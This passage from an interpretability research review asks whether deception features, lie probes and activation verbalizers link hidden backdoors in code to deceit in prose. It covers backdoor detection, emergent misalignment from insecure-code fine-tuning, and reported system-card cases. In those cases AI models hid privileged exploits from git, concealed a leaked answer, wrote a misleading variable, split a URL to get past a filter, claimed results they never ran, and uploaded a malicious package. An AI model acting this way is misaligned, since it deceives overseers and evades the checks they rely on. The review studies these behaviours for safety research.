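Other probes show similar gaps. Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, asked models from four families to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The models labeled 41–89% of that period's false beliefs as true, compared with 3–6% without the persona, and a truth probe's readings shifted with their answers. Yet removing the truth directions reduced the persona's effect by at most 13%. A probe at the answer position correlated with the models' answers at 0.82–0.94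 but accounted for only 1–18% of the effect.

A related result may help to explain *Ghost Hunt*. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, applied the same steering to four models while they filled in questionnaires about taking risks and while they performed risky tasks. The directions that changed what the models reported were largely separate from those that changed what they did. Writing a backdoor is a behaviour, so a direction built from the question "Are you a helpful AI?" might change how a model describes itself without changing the code it writes.

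Even successful steering would not prove that code and prose share a concept. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks, depending on the vector's strength. A direction that produced hidden passwords in code at one strength and deceitful friends in prose at another might therefore have two unrelated effects. A steering study of code and prose should use the same strengths in both.

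### SAE features in backdoored models

SAEs can help show whether backdoored models have a general "triggered" signal. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, studied backdoors with very different effects. Depending on the backdoor, a trigger made the model answer harmful requests, refuse harmless ones, misjudge the sentiment of a review, give dangerous advice to users in a particular country, or print "WE ARE WATCHING YOU". Another backdoor made the model refuse to work until it received a password.

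For each backdoor, the researchers ran the same triggered prompts through the original model and the backdoored one, then listed the ten SAE features whose activity changed most. Five features appeared on at least two of the three lists used for the search. Steering these features often affected other backdoors too. For example, suppressing one of them stopped the refusal backdoor completely and reduced the success of the dangerous-advice backdoor by 81%. It did nothing to stop one of the sentiment backdoors, and none of the five features worked on every backdoor.

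These behaviours have little in common except that each has a hidden trigger, so the overlap fits a partly shared signal for triggered behaviour better than a concept of deceit. Some of the overlap could also come from fine-tuning, which can leave traces in a model's activations even on unrelated text, though the steering results make this less likely to be the whole explanation. None of the backdoors involved code.

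Mahmoud and colleagues also steered along the direction of a "defection probe" trained to distinguish aligned from misaligned behaviour. Steering towards misalignment produced the backdoored behaviour on 41–100% of prompts without a trigger. Steering away from it reduced the attacks' success by at most 44%, and by less than 5% for three of the six backdoors tested. So the direction can cause the behaviour, but the trigger doesn't seem to depend on it. The 100% results are weaker evidence because they come from the sentiment backdoors, where a review is either positive or negative and any push that favours one label could produce the attacker's answer.

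In *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026) measured each SAE feature in a clean model and a poisoned one, with and without the trigger, to separate the trigger's effect from the backdoor's. In a backdoored news classifier, one feature's activity averaged 14.1 when the poisoned model received the trigger and 0.5 or less in the other three cases. The feature can't represent the trigger's words alone, because it stayed low when the clean model received the same words.

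When the attackers added the trigger to training examples and changed their labels, 27–35 of the 60 most influential features were of this type, depending on the trigger. When they added the trigger only to examples that already had the label they wanted, the number fell to 10–16, and more of the effect came from features with ordinary uses. This supports Anthropic's warning, since the way a backdoor was trained in affected how clearly it showed up in the features.

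*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) is the SAE study closest to the sleeper agents work. It uses a 360-million-parameter model trained to write database queries that are safe when a comment gives the year as 2023 and open to SQL injection when it gives 2024. Kumar trained an SAE on the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations on the same text. The best feature had a precision of 1.0, meaning every text it flagged contained the trigger. A crosscoder, which learns features from both models' activations together, found almost nothing.

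The feature's recall was 0.25, which was the highest possible value because Kumar counted a feature as active on only 125 texts (the top 5% of the 2,500 test texts), while 500 texts contained the trigger. Its precision was perfect, but the test could not distinguish a feature for insecure code from one for the fine-tuned model's reaction to "2024", because none of the texts combined that year with a task other than writing a query.

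Such clean results may also depend on the backdoors being simple. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to use SAE features to work out what triggers a known bad behaviour. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* (2026) tested a range of methods on a benchmark that includes a backdoor designed to escape detection. Some methods detected that a model had been poisoned, but none reliably found the backdoor.

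### From one kind of lie to another

A probe trained on prose can't be expected to work on code if it fails on other prose. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on fabrications, exaggerations and omissions, then tested them on four other kinds of lie told by Mistral Small 3.1, a 24-billion-parameter model. The table shows AUROCs for an ordinary linear probe at two depths. The last column is for a probe trained on the same kind of lie it was tested on, which indicates how much information the later layer contains. That probe had an advantage because it read the activations after a follow-up question about whether the answer was deceptive.

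| Kind of lie | 20% depth | 66% depth | Trained on the same kind, 66% depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming a false identity, such as being human | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Choosing a wrong answer in a harmful context | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denying knowledge of how to do something dangerous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The activations evidently contained a lot of information about each kind of lie, but a direction learned from other lies often missed it. The AUROC of 0.13 in the bottom row means that the honest answer scored as more deceptive than the lie 87% of the time. In that test, the honest answer admits to dangerous knowledge and the lie sounds like a safe refusal, so a probe that partly tracked how harmful an answer sounds would rank the two in the wrong order. Moustafa and colleagues also suspect that these lies are entangled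 with the model's safety training.

Training a probe on all three types of lies together never gave the best result, and the best single type changed with the test and the layer. A prose probe's performance on code could also vary with the kind of backdoor. If it scored 0.9 on hidden passwords and 0.1 on disguised SQL injections, its average would be 0.5, and a researcher might conclude that it detected nothing. Studies should therefore report results separately for each kind of backdoor.

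The researchers also compared raw activations with SAE features, using Gemma 2 27B and an SAE with 131,072 features. Averaged over seven kinds of probe, the AUROCs for the four tests were 0.66, 0.53, 0.51 and 0.46 with raw activations, and 0.67, 0.51, 0.51 and 0.42 with SAE features. Most of these values are close to chance, so they are little help in judging which method is better. Probes trained on the same kind of lie they were tested on give a more useful comparison. They scored 0.61–0.92 with raw activations, and using SAE features changed the scores by at most 0.03. The SAE kept most of the usable information about the lies but did not make it easier to find.

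This may also help explain why the deception features stayed inactive in the Secret Agenda study. The information about the lie could have been spread across features with other labels.

Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, found SAE features that do change when a model lies on request. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B whether simple statements were true, and told them to answer honestly, to answer deceptively, or just to answer. Feature activity was similar under the honest and neutral instructions but changed sharply under the deceptive one, mostly in the early and middle layers. However, the deceptive instruction called the model "dishonest", and features that respond to this word would show the same change. Asking for wrong answers without mentioning dishonesty would have been a better control.

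### Probes on coding agents

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test so far of a lie detector on sabotage through code. Its dataset has 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a statement that the model should know to be false. About three quarters of the transcripts came from existing datasets, with a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a true or false reply. The rest included deception games and assistants that misreported what their tools had returned.

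The researchers then tested the probes on AI agents that used tools to do computer tasks. In some runs, the agent also had instructions to complete a hidden side task that the user had not requested. After each tool call, the researchers inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They ran the probe once with the reply "Yes" and once with the reply "No", which was a lie if the agent had just worked on the side task. They used the difference between the two scores as their measure.

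The probes' best AUROCs were 98.7% on 14 scenarios from the SHADE-Arena benchmark and 98.0% on 628 main tasks from the BashArena benchmark. The best monitors that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning reached 97.7% and 97.6%. The harmless examples included steps where the agent had its secret instructions but had not yet begun its side task, so the probes must have responded to more than the presence of those instructions.

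More training data probably helps explain why these probes transferred so much better than those of Moustafa and colleagues, who used 1,000 examples of lies and honest answers from their main source. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that performance on SHADE-Arena was still rising at about 153,000 examples. Larger models also gave better results than the smallest ones. The best probes were often not single directions. On the largest version of each model family, averaging linear probes from several layers came within 0.05 of the best AUROC, except on Kimi K3. There it reached 0.89, compared with 0.98 for small networks that combine information across layers and tokens. If lies in different settings correspond to different directions, a more flexible probe can learn several of them, so its success is weaker evidence for one shared direction.

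Hollinsworth and colleagues also included a comparison that the Secret Agenda study lacked. They fine-tuned one model to hide a goal, added seven existing models of the same kind, and asked each about goals it had and goals it didn't. The same denial could therefore be a lie from one model and true from another. The AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7% for five of the eight models, 81% and 83% for two that conceal a gender, and 63% for one trained to hide its ability in mathematics. Further tests suggest that this last model may not have believed it had the hidden goal when asked.

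The agent results are limited evidence on whether directions learned from prose reveal sabotage in code. The training data included some transcripts of agents using tools, so the probes did not learn from prose alone. More importantly, the probes were applied to the activations on an English question and its answer, so they may detect a false statement about the code without responding to anything in the code. The agent also knew what it had just done and had been told to do it, whereas a model reading someone else's login routine has to work out what the second password is for.

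For a stricter test, a researcher could train the same probes only on the conversations, leave out the follow-up question, and score the tokens of programs that someone else had written, some with a backdoor and some with an honest mistake. If a probe scored the backdoors higher, the direction it learned from prose would also help distinguish sabotage from honest mistakes in code.

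## Do concealment features fire when newer models act through code?

A coding agent's transcript contains both its English reasoning and the commands it runs, so researchers can see which features are active on each. Anthropic did this analysis on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it offered only to selected partners. The model's *System Card* (2026) reports that features for concealment and manipulation were active, in some cases on the code itself, while early versions hid their own rule-breaking.

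During internal testing, Anthropic saw early versions of the model try to hide disallowed actions in fewer than 0.001% of interactions, and it found no clear case in the final version. The SAE was trained on activations from about two thirds of the way through the model, later than the halfway point used for Claude 3 Sonnet.

### Searching training transcripts for strong features

Anthropic began with a list of concepts, including deception, unsafe behaviour and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). An automated pipeline built pairs of contrasting texts for these concepts and used them to find matching features. The researchers then regularly sampled transcripts from the later stages of training and flagged any on which a feature's highest activity fell in the top 1% of a comparison set. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups, and people reviewed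 the most worrying ones.

If the scores for the 100 features were independent, about 63% of ordinary transcripts would exceed this cutoff on at least one feature, so the results depend heavily on the later filtering. The pipeline discarded groups in which a feature was active only because the model was reading about the concept or writing fiction in which a character invoked it. At least some of these features evidently responded to prose as well as to an agent's actions, but Anthropic does not report which ones or how often.

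In one flagged transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched for files about how its task would be graded. In another, the model could not finish a browser task with the tools it had, so it opened an application finder and ran commands from there. Features for "snooping and stealthy investigation" and "security bypass" were active. In a third, a feature for "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active when the model emptied some files because it had no tool to delete them. The tool was missing because of a bug and emptying the files was a valid solution, so a feature with a strongly moral label can be active on a fairly harmless workaround.

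### A workaround that removed itself

The clearest example of concealment comes from an internal coding session in which the model needed to edit files it had no permission to change. After a long search, it found that it could add code to a configuration file and have that code run with privileges the model was not supposed to have. The model called this approach "sneaky", and features related to backdoors, vulnerabilities and malware were active as it wrote its plan.

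The model designed the added code to disable itself after running. In a comment, it explained that this would keep later file comparisons clean, an explanation Anthropic considers technically plausible. But a feature for concealed or deceptive actions was active on the configuration line that triggered the exploit, and features for strategic manipulation were active on the cleanup commands.

The system card's introduction appears to describe the same episode. It adds that the model kept its edits out of the history in git, which tracks changes to code. Anyone relying on that history would have missed the edits, so the code did conceal something, whatever the model represented internally.

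In a second cover-up, the model had instructions not to read the database records that contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, it wrote an overly broad search that returned the answer. The model submitted the leaked number without disclosing where it came from, and widened the confidence interval so that the result would look "tight but not implausibly tight". Features for strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active on this reasoning, but no concerning features were active on the search.

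Anthropic takes the features' inactivity during the search as a sign that the search was an accident. Their inactivity also shows that they are not active on everything the model does in such a session. But the model had not yet seen the answer when it wrote the search, so nothing in the transcript showed that it had broken a rule. A feature that tracks visible rule-breaking, regardless of intent, would also have been inactive.

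### Did the features respond to code or to English?

The table lists the main cases in which Anthropic reports what the model was writing when particular features were active.

| Session | What the model was writing | Form | Features reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions workaround | Plan for a "sneaky" change | English | Backdoors, vulnerabilities, malware |
| Permissions workaround | Line that triggered the exploit | Code | Concealed or deceptive actions |
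| Permissions workaround | Cleanup commands | Code | Strategic manipulation |
| Blocked permissions flag | Comment explaining a workaround | English within code | Evasion, secrecy, policy violation |
| Leaked answer | Search that was too broad | Code | None of concern |
| Leaked answer | Reasoning about the confidence interval | English | Avoiding suspicion, strategic manipulation |

Features for strategic manipulation were active on both English reasoning and commands, although Anthropic may be referring to several features with similar labels. This is closer to shared activity between code and prose than anything in the Claude 3 Sonnet paper, which did not show the secrecy feature responding to code.

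However, these features may have been activated by the model's earlier description of its plan as sneaky rather than by the code, because an activation on a line of code also carries information about earlier text. Researchers could test this by giving the model the finished configuration file without the plan. If the concealment feature were still active on the same line, that would show that the code alone is enough to activate it.

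The session with the blocked flag partly addresses this problem. A safety classifier stopped the model from writing a script that included a dangerous permissions flag. The model agreed with the block, but then left a place in the script for the user to add the flag at launch, and explained this in a comment. Features for secrecy and evasion were active on the comment, even though it mentioned neither. So the features were not just responding to words in the comment, though they could still have been responding to the earlier block.

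It is also unclear how broad the features are. Anthropic shows the passages that most strongly activate each one and the words it makes the model more likely to write. Labels based on the strongest examples can be misleading for other text, and Anthropic does not report how often each feature is active on ordinary code or on stories about deceit.

The permissions session involved separate features for backdoors and for concealment. Anthropic does not list every feature active on each token, so the backdoor features may also have been active on the configuration line. But the evidence suggests that several related features were active during one deceptive act, not that a single feature covers both a code backdoor and a treacherous friend.

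### Steering with features and emotions

Anthropic also steered a feature for "unsafe and risky code", but in a different session. A user had asked the model to submit a signed code change, and the model lacked the credentials to sign it. It searched for them and eventually tried to extract them from another program's memory. The feature was most active when the model suggested tools for reading that memory.

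Steering the feature in either direction reduced the model's search for credentials. The model pursued the task by ordinary means when the researchers weakened the feature, and often refused to continue, calling the task unsafe, when they strengthened it. In some other sessions, moderate strengthening made the bad behaviour more common, and refusals became the main response only at higher strengths. Anthropic attributes this to the feature representing both the risky action and a negative judgement of it.

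In Claude 3 Sonnet, by contrast, strengthening the unsafe-code feature produced a buffer overflow. Features with nearly the same label can therefore have opposite effects, depending on the model, the task and the strength. A steering test for shared features that used only one strength could easily be misleading. A feature that produced backdoors in code but refusals in stories might still represent the same concept in both.

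Anthropic also compared the unsafe-code feature with directions for emotions, learned from stories about characters who feel them. The ten most similar emotions were all negative and intense. The top three were "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", with a cosine similarity of 0.13. That is low, but outside the range of −0.03 to 0.03 that would contain about 95% of random pairs in a space with 4,000 dimensions. This suggests that the unsafe-code feature overlaps slightly with directions learned from fiction, though with those for anger and disgust, not deceit.

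The emotion directions also affected what the model did. The researchers took transcripts in which it had taken destructive actions without permission, such as deleting files, cut them off just before that point, and let the model continue. Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often, while steering towards frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect. Directions learned from prose can therefore change how an agent acts through code. But Anthropic doesn't report steering the concealment or manipulation features in the cover-up sessions, so we don't know whether those features contributed to the cover-ups.

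### Turning activations into descriptions

Anthropic also used an "activation verbalizer", a language model that describes activations in English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, explain how it works. The verbalizer (AV) is a copy of the model under study. It receives a single activation *h* and writes a description *z*. A second copy of the model, the reconstructor (AR), which uses only the layers up to the one under study, receives the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Together they form a natural language autoencoder, or NLA. Training minimises the average error:

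$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert^2, \qquad z \sim \mathrm{AV}(h)$$

The reconstructor learns to predict activations from descriptions, and the verbalizer learns to write descriptions that reduce the reconstructor's error. The researchers score the reconstructions by the fraction of variance in the activations that they explain, so always guessing the average activation would score 0 and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The NLAs they evaluated scored 0.6–0.8.

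This training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote when asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at a given point in a text. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

In the permissions session, the verbalizer described the cleanup as "cleanup to avoid detection", which is consistent with the manipulation features. This is useful support because the verbalizer does not depend on the SAE's dictionary or labels. It can also describe concepts that the dictionary lacks. When Mythos Preview deleted a test file in another session, the verbalizer's descriptions mentioned a grader on about 10% of tokens, but Anthropic found no SAE feature for this and suspects that the SAE was too small to have learned one.

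However, the verbalizer is only partly independent of the SAE. Both read activations from the same model, so an earlier mention of a "sneaky" plan could influence both. The verbalizer is also a language model with knowledge of security, so it might add a motive to its description even if the activation represented only "commands that undo earlier changes". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think a verbalizer's descriptions could include inferences that go beyond the activation. They expect less of this from SAEs, which use much simpler calculations.

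The researchers also found that the descriptions often contained false claims about the text the model had read, and that further training did not make these less common. Claims about general themes were more reliable than specific details, and claims that recurred across nearby tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers could check claims about the text, but not those about the model's reasoning.

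In one of the researchers' examples, a tool for running code was rigged to return 492 for a calculation whose answer was 491. Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive anyone. A separate analysis of SAE features supported their view that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool.

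The researchers also use NLAs for steering. They edit a description, reconstruct an activation from each version, and add the difference to the model's activation. When they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and edited related words in the description of a half-finished couplet, the rhyme changed about half the time. In a similar experiment on the cover-up, researchers could replace "to avoid detection" with "to keep the files tidy" and check whether the model still hid its changes.

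### A misleading variable and a disguised address

The NLA's most relevant result for code that misrepresents itself comes from a different task, in which Mythos Preview had instructions not to use macros (small programs that automate steps in an application). It used them anyway and, at the top of its script, set a variable called "No_macro_used" to "True". Nothing in the script used this variable. Anthropic reports that the verbalizer described the variable as a "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics", although the model never wrote anything about a trick.

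Compared with the "sneaky" plan, this case is better evidence that the model represents a mismatch between what code is claimed to do and what it does, because the description could not have come from the model admitting in English that it was being deceptive. But the verbalizer could have inferred the trick from an activation that represented only the ban on macros and the false statement. Anthropic also did not test whether the representation affected what the model wrote.

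Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) describes a similar case. During a test, Mythos 5 had instructions not to access the internet directly, and a filter rejected its first attempt. The model wrote that it would check whether the network was reachable, then split the web address into fragments to get it past the filter. The NLA described this as a "string concatenation trick to bypass URL filter".

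The signal was on the code, while the model's English reasoning gave an innocent explanation. However, the description also accurately states what the code does, and the filter had just rejected the address. The description shows that the model probably represented the purpose of the fragments, which it needed to do to write them. Anthropic warns that an NLA description shows only that the model associates its situation with a concept, not that it is reasoning about the concept or acting on it.

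For these models, Anthropic relied mainly on linear probes and NLAs. It ran the probes on every transcript during most of the later training, a much broader search than before. But it did not report results for the earlier SAE features, so we can't tell whether the features for concealment and strategic manipulation would also have been active on the disguised address.

### Later findings and more cautious claims

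Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 identified patterns it called "awareness of wrongdoing" and "fabrication awareness". In one coding session, an early version of the model that could not run code wrote two strategies for the computer opponent in a browser game and told the user that one "wins decisively" in its runs. The NLA's descriptions included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session".

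In this case, the model lied about code in ordinary English, so the result provides little evidence about features that respond to deceptive code. It is also hard to tell how common these patterns are, because Anthropic mostly used transcripts it had already flagged as concerning and asked a Claude-based investigator to look for differences between the model's internal representations and what it said.

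Anthropic drew a more cautious conclusion from a real security incident. During an exercise, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model repeatedly claimed to be in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic initially accepted this explanation, but later said it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on the model's statements. Anthropic's interpretability analyses "weakly suggested" that some of those statements were inconsistent with the model's internal state, or expressed more confidence than that state reflected.

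### Deceptive intent or a suspicious topic?

Anthropic interpreted the features in the Mythos Preview cover-ups as a sign that the early versions were "aware their actions were deceptive". The timing of the features in both cover-ups supports this interpretation, as does the verbalizer output about avoiding detection.

The features may instead mark topics such as security, restrictions and rule-breaking. All of the sessions involved these topics, and the guilt feature was active even when the model found a valid way around a missing tool. The session with the blocked flag is especially hard to reconcile with Anthropic's interpretation, because secrecy features were active even though the verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model considered its workaround legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features in that session tracked the model's getting around a check, not a belief that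 doing so was wrong.

The model might also represent concealment as a property of the code without intending to deceive anyone. A security instructor who writes a self-deleting exploit for a class knows that it hides its traces, but isn't deceiving the students. I think this narrower interpretation fits the evidence best, because it explains why concealment features were active on code that hid something, and it doesn't assume that those features track the model's motives.

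Researchers could help separate these explanations by giving the model the same self-deleting code in three settings: an unauthorised change, a security test requested by the system's owner, and a lesson on how such code works. They could also include an ordinary script that deletes its temporary files. Features that track deceptive intent should be active mainly in the first setting. Features that track concealment should be active in all three, and features that track cleanup should be active in all three and on the ordinary script.

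## Why does training on insecure code change a model's prose?

If a model uses one feature for both hidden exploits and betrayal, training it to hide exploits in code should also change its prose. Researchers can test this by fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a small dataset. Models fine-tuned to give users vulnerable code without telling them do start to give harmful and deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code. But the feature that best explains this change seems to represent a type of character, and training on bad advice that contains no code also strengthens it.

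### Insecure code and the educational control

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues describe an experiment they first published in February 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests adapted from *Sleeper Agents*, each answered only with vulnerable code. In one example, the user asks for a function that copies a file. The code does this, but it also gives every account on the computer permission to change the copy, and no comment mentions it. Unlike a sleeper agent, this model learned to insert vulnerabilities without a trigger.

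The original GPT-4o never gave misaligned answers to eight unrelated questions, but the fine-tuned model did 20% of the time. For example, it suggested that a user who was fed up with her husband hire a hitman. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. However, they had selected the eight questions. Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the rate was only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

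In a control, the training data contained the same vulnerable code, but the user explicitly asked for it, for example for a class on security. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned on the same questions, so flawed code alone can't explain the misalignment. The two datasets differ in whether someone is being misled. A feature for unsafe code, like the one in Claude 3 Sonnet, could respond equally to both.

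Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found further signs that deception is involved. They repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, whose accuracy on a deception test was 26.9% after training on insecure code and 50.0% after training on secure code, the largest gap on any of their tests. They tentatively suggest that the model treats undisclosed vulnerabilities as a kind of deception.

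But deception also increases after other kinds of training. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured eight kinds of bad behaviour in eight open models, each fine-tuned on 13 datasets. Deception increased more than any other behaviour for nine of the datasets, which covered subjects as different as finance and mathematics. For insecure code, the paper highlights a change in discrimination, and the models gave no misaligned answers to the original eight questions.

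### Does it matter whether the user is misled?

With the educational request, the user knows the code is insecure and has also asked for it. A model trained on the original data might therefore learn to ignore what the user wants or to harm the user, neither of which requires deceit. To separate these possibilities from deceit, a third dataset could have the user ask for ordinary code and the assistant return the same vulnerable code with a comment that openly describes the flaw. If models trained on this version stayed well behaved, concealment would be the likely cause of the original models' misbehavior.

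Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) later reported in *Conditional misalignment* that GPT-4.1 trained on the educational control data also gives misaligned answers when a prompt says the task is for educational purposes. Nobody was misled in that training data, so deceiving a user can't be necessary for the effect. The educational framing may partly limit where the misalignment appears. Mixing in harmless data can have a similar result. GPT-4o trained on 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary chat gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, but 25.0% of the time when told to format its answers as Python strings.

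Nadaf's study comes closest to separating concealment from mere insecurity. It compares the two framings of the same code in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a general-purpose open model from Alibaba. For each unrelated question $q_i$, Nadaf took one misaligned answer $a_i^+$ and one aligned answer $a_i^-$ and measured how strongly the model favoured the misaligned one:

$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left[\log p(a_i^+ \mid q_i) - \log p(a_i^- \mid q_i)\right]$$

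Nadaf then calculated how the first training step would change *M*. On 69% of 75 groups of prompts, the undisclosed version pushed the model further towards misaligned answers than the educational version did. The difference was small, about 7% of the push that both versions shared, and a first step on harmless chat had a stronger effect than either version.

After 375 steps, the undisclosed version produced misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time and the educational version 4.5–8.0%. The framing affected the model's first update but did not produce the expected difference in its eventual behaviour. Insecure code has only a weak effect on this model, so the reversal is hard to interpret, but it does not support the idea that concealment drives the spread.

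### The toxic-persona feature

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the features responsible in GPT-4o (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on middle-layer activations from the model before its chat training. They ran 44 English questions through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning and ranked the features by how much their average activity increased. The ranking combined results from nine fine-tuned models, one trained on insecure code and eight on obviously bad advice.

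An increase in activity could be a side effect, so the researchers steered GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 features. They added each feature's direction at 0.4 times the typical size of an activation, then tried strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 on the 40 features that caused the most misalignment. For each feature, they used the highest strength that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent.

Feature #10 in the ranking had the strongest effect. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. When a user offered to grant the steered GPT-4o a wish, it asked for "unlimited control over the lives of all people". The change in the feature's activity also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones across the code and advice datasets.

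The feature responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, such as two airmen laughing about their wartime attacks. It also responds to prompts that tell a chatbot to play a character without morals. Its peak activity distinguished these prompts from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.96. The researchers therefore call it the "toxic persona" feature.

A steering experiment also gives evidence for why training strengthens this feature. Steering the original GPT-4o with the feature made the answers in all the bad-advice datasets more probable and those in almost all the good-advice datasets less probable. Training makes its examples more probable, and strengthening a bad character is an easy way to fit bad advice. The character then affects other answers too.

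The feature was already more active when 5% of the training data was insecure code, although the model showed no broad misalignment until the share reached 75%. Training on correct prose could largely undo the effect of the code. After about 35 small training steps on good health advice, only 0.5% of the model's answers were misaligned, but it still wrote insecure code more often than a model retrained on secure code. Broad misalignment is therefore at least partly separate from the tendency to write insecure code.

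### A character or a concept of deceit?

Training on insecure code could change a model's prose by making it write more like a malicious author. A language model learns to predict text by many kinds of authors, and one who secretly harms users is also more likely to threaten people or praise violence. The change in prose could happen without a shared concept of a hidden threat, so the login routine with its second password would not need to activate a betrayal feature.

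One of Schreiber and Goldstein's examples fits this explanation. They asked models to complete a sentence about what they would do if someone they trusted betrayed them. After training on secure code, DeepSeek-V3.1, a large open model, wrote that it would end the friendship. After training on insecure code, it wrote that it would track the person down and shoot them. The second answer is violent but not treacherous, so it suggests a change in the model's persona more than a concept of betrayal.

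OpenAI also found that training on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects caused more misalignment than training on insecure code, so the effect doesn't depend on a concept of backdoors. Deceit could still be a common factor, because bad advice presented as good advice misleads the user. But steering GPT-4o with the toxic-persona feature made it recommend more illegal acts without making it less accurate, whereas a feature for deceit would probably reduce accuracy.

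Training data that misleads nobody can also cause some emergent misalignment, which makes deceit less likely to be the common factor. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found this effect using data in which an assistant expresses unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. In Qwen2.5-32B, the misalignment direction from this dataset had a cosine similarity of 0.80 with the one from bad medical advice.

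| Training data | Contains code? | Is the user misled? | Effect on unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed vulnerabilities | Yes | Yes | 20% misaligned in GPT-4o on the eight selected questions |
| Same code, requested for a class | Yes | No | No broad misalignment without cues from training |
| Bad advice | No | Yes | More misalignment than insecure code in GPT-4o |
| Unpopular tastes | No | No | Some misalignment |

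Li and colleagues also question whether there is a single bad character. In Olmo 3.1 32B, another open model, the similarity between the directions from medical and financial advice was 0.77, but between those from medical advice and insecure code it was −0.04. Removing the medical-advice direction from the model trained on medical advice lowered its misalignment from 4.48% to 1.30%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.28%.

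These low similarities may partly reflect the format of the training data. When Li and colleagues rewrote the unpopular tastes as Python functions, the similarity with medical advice fell from 0.80 to −0.12, although the content was the same. A feature like the toxic persona could also contribute to both directions without making them similar, because two directions of length 1 that share a component of 0.3 and are otherwise perpendicular have a similarity of only 0.09. But a shared feature would not explain why removing one direction made the other model worse.

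Nadaf found more overlap by starting with a description of the speaker's character. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B identical responses, preceded by an English instruction that described the speaker as either reckless or cautious, and recorded how its activations differed. The main directions of difference overlapped across four subjects, including code, with an average score of 0.513, compared with 0.0008 for random directions. Adding these directions to the original model made as many as 45.4% of its answers misaligned. This is good evidence that a description of a character affects how the model processes both code and prose. However, the description was in English for every subject, and it concerned recklessness rather than deceit.

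### The effect in a code-specialised model

Betley and colleagues also found emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a model Alibaba specialised for code. Its misalignment rate on the main questions stayed below about 10%, lower than GPT-4o's. The models trained on secure and insecure code started to differ in their prose after about 40 training steps, when the security of their code already differed.

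Schreiber and Goldstein found a consistent effect in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-Coder was not among them and, at 32 billion parameters, is much smaller than those two. Its specialisation in code might make it more susceptible, but we can't tell from this comparison because the studies used different questions and training settings.

After fine-tuning, the version of Qwen2.5-Coder without chat training answered every question with code, so Betley and colleagues placed their questions inside a small web application for the model to complete. When trained on insecure code, this version gave misaligned answers at a high rate, and more often than the chat version did in the same setting. Some answers were hard to classify, such as a script that displays "join my cult" on a web page, which is both insecure code and a misaligned message. Still,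 the result shows that insecure code can cause misaligned answers in a model without chat training.

Other researchers reduced the effect in the chat version roughly tenfold by removing selected directions from its activations during fine-tuning (*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, 2026). The spread from code to prose therefore depends on directions that researchers can identify, but this result doesn't show whether those directions represent deceit.

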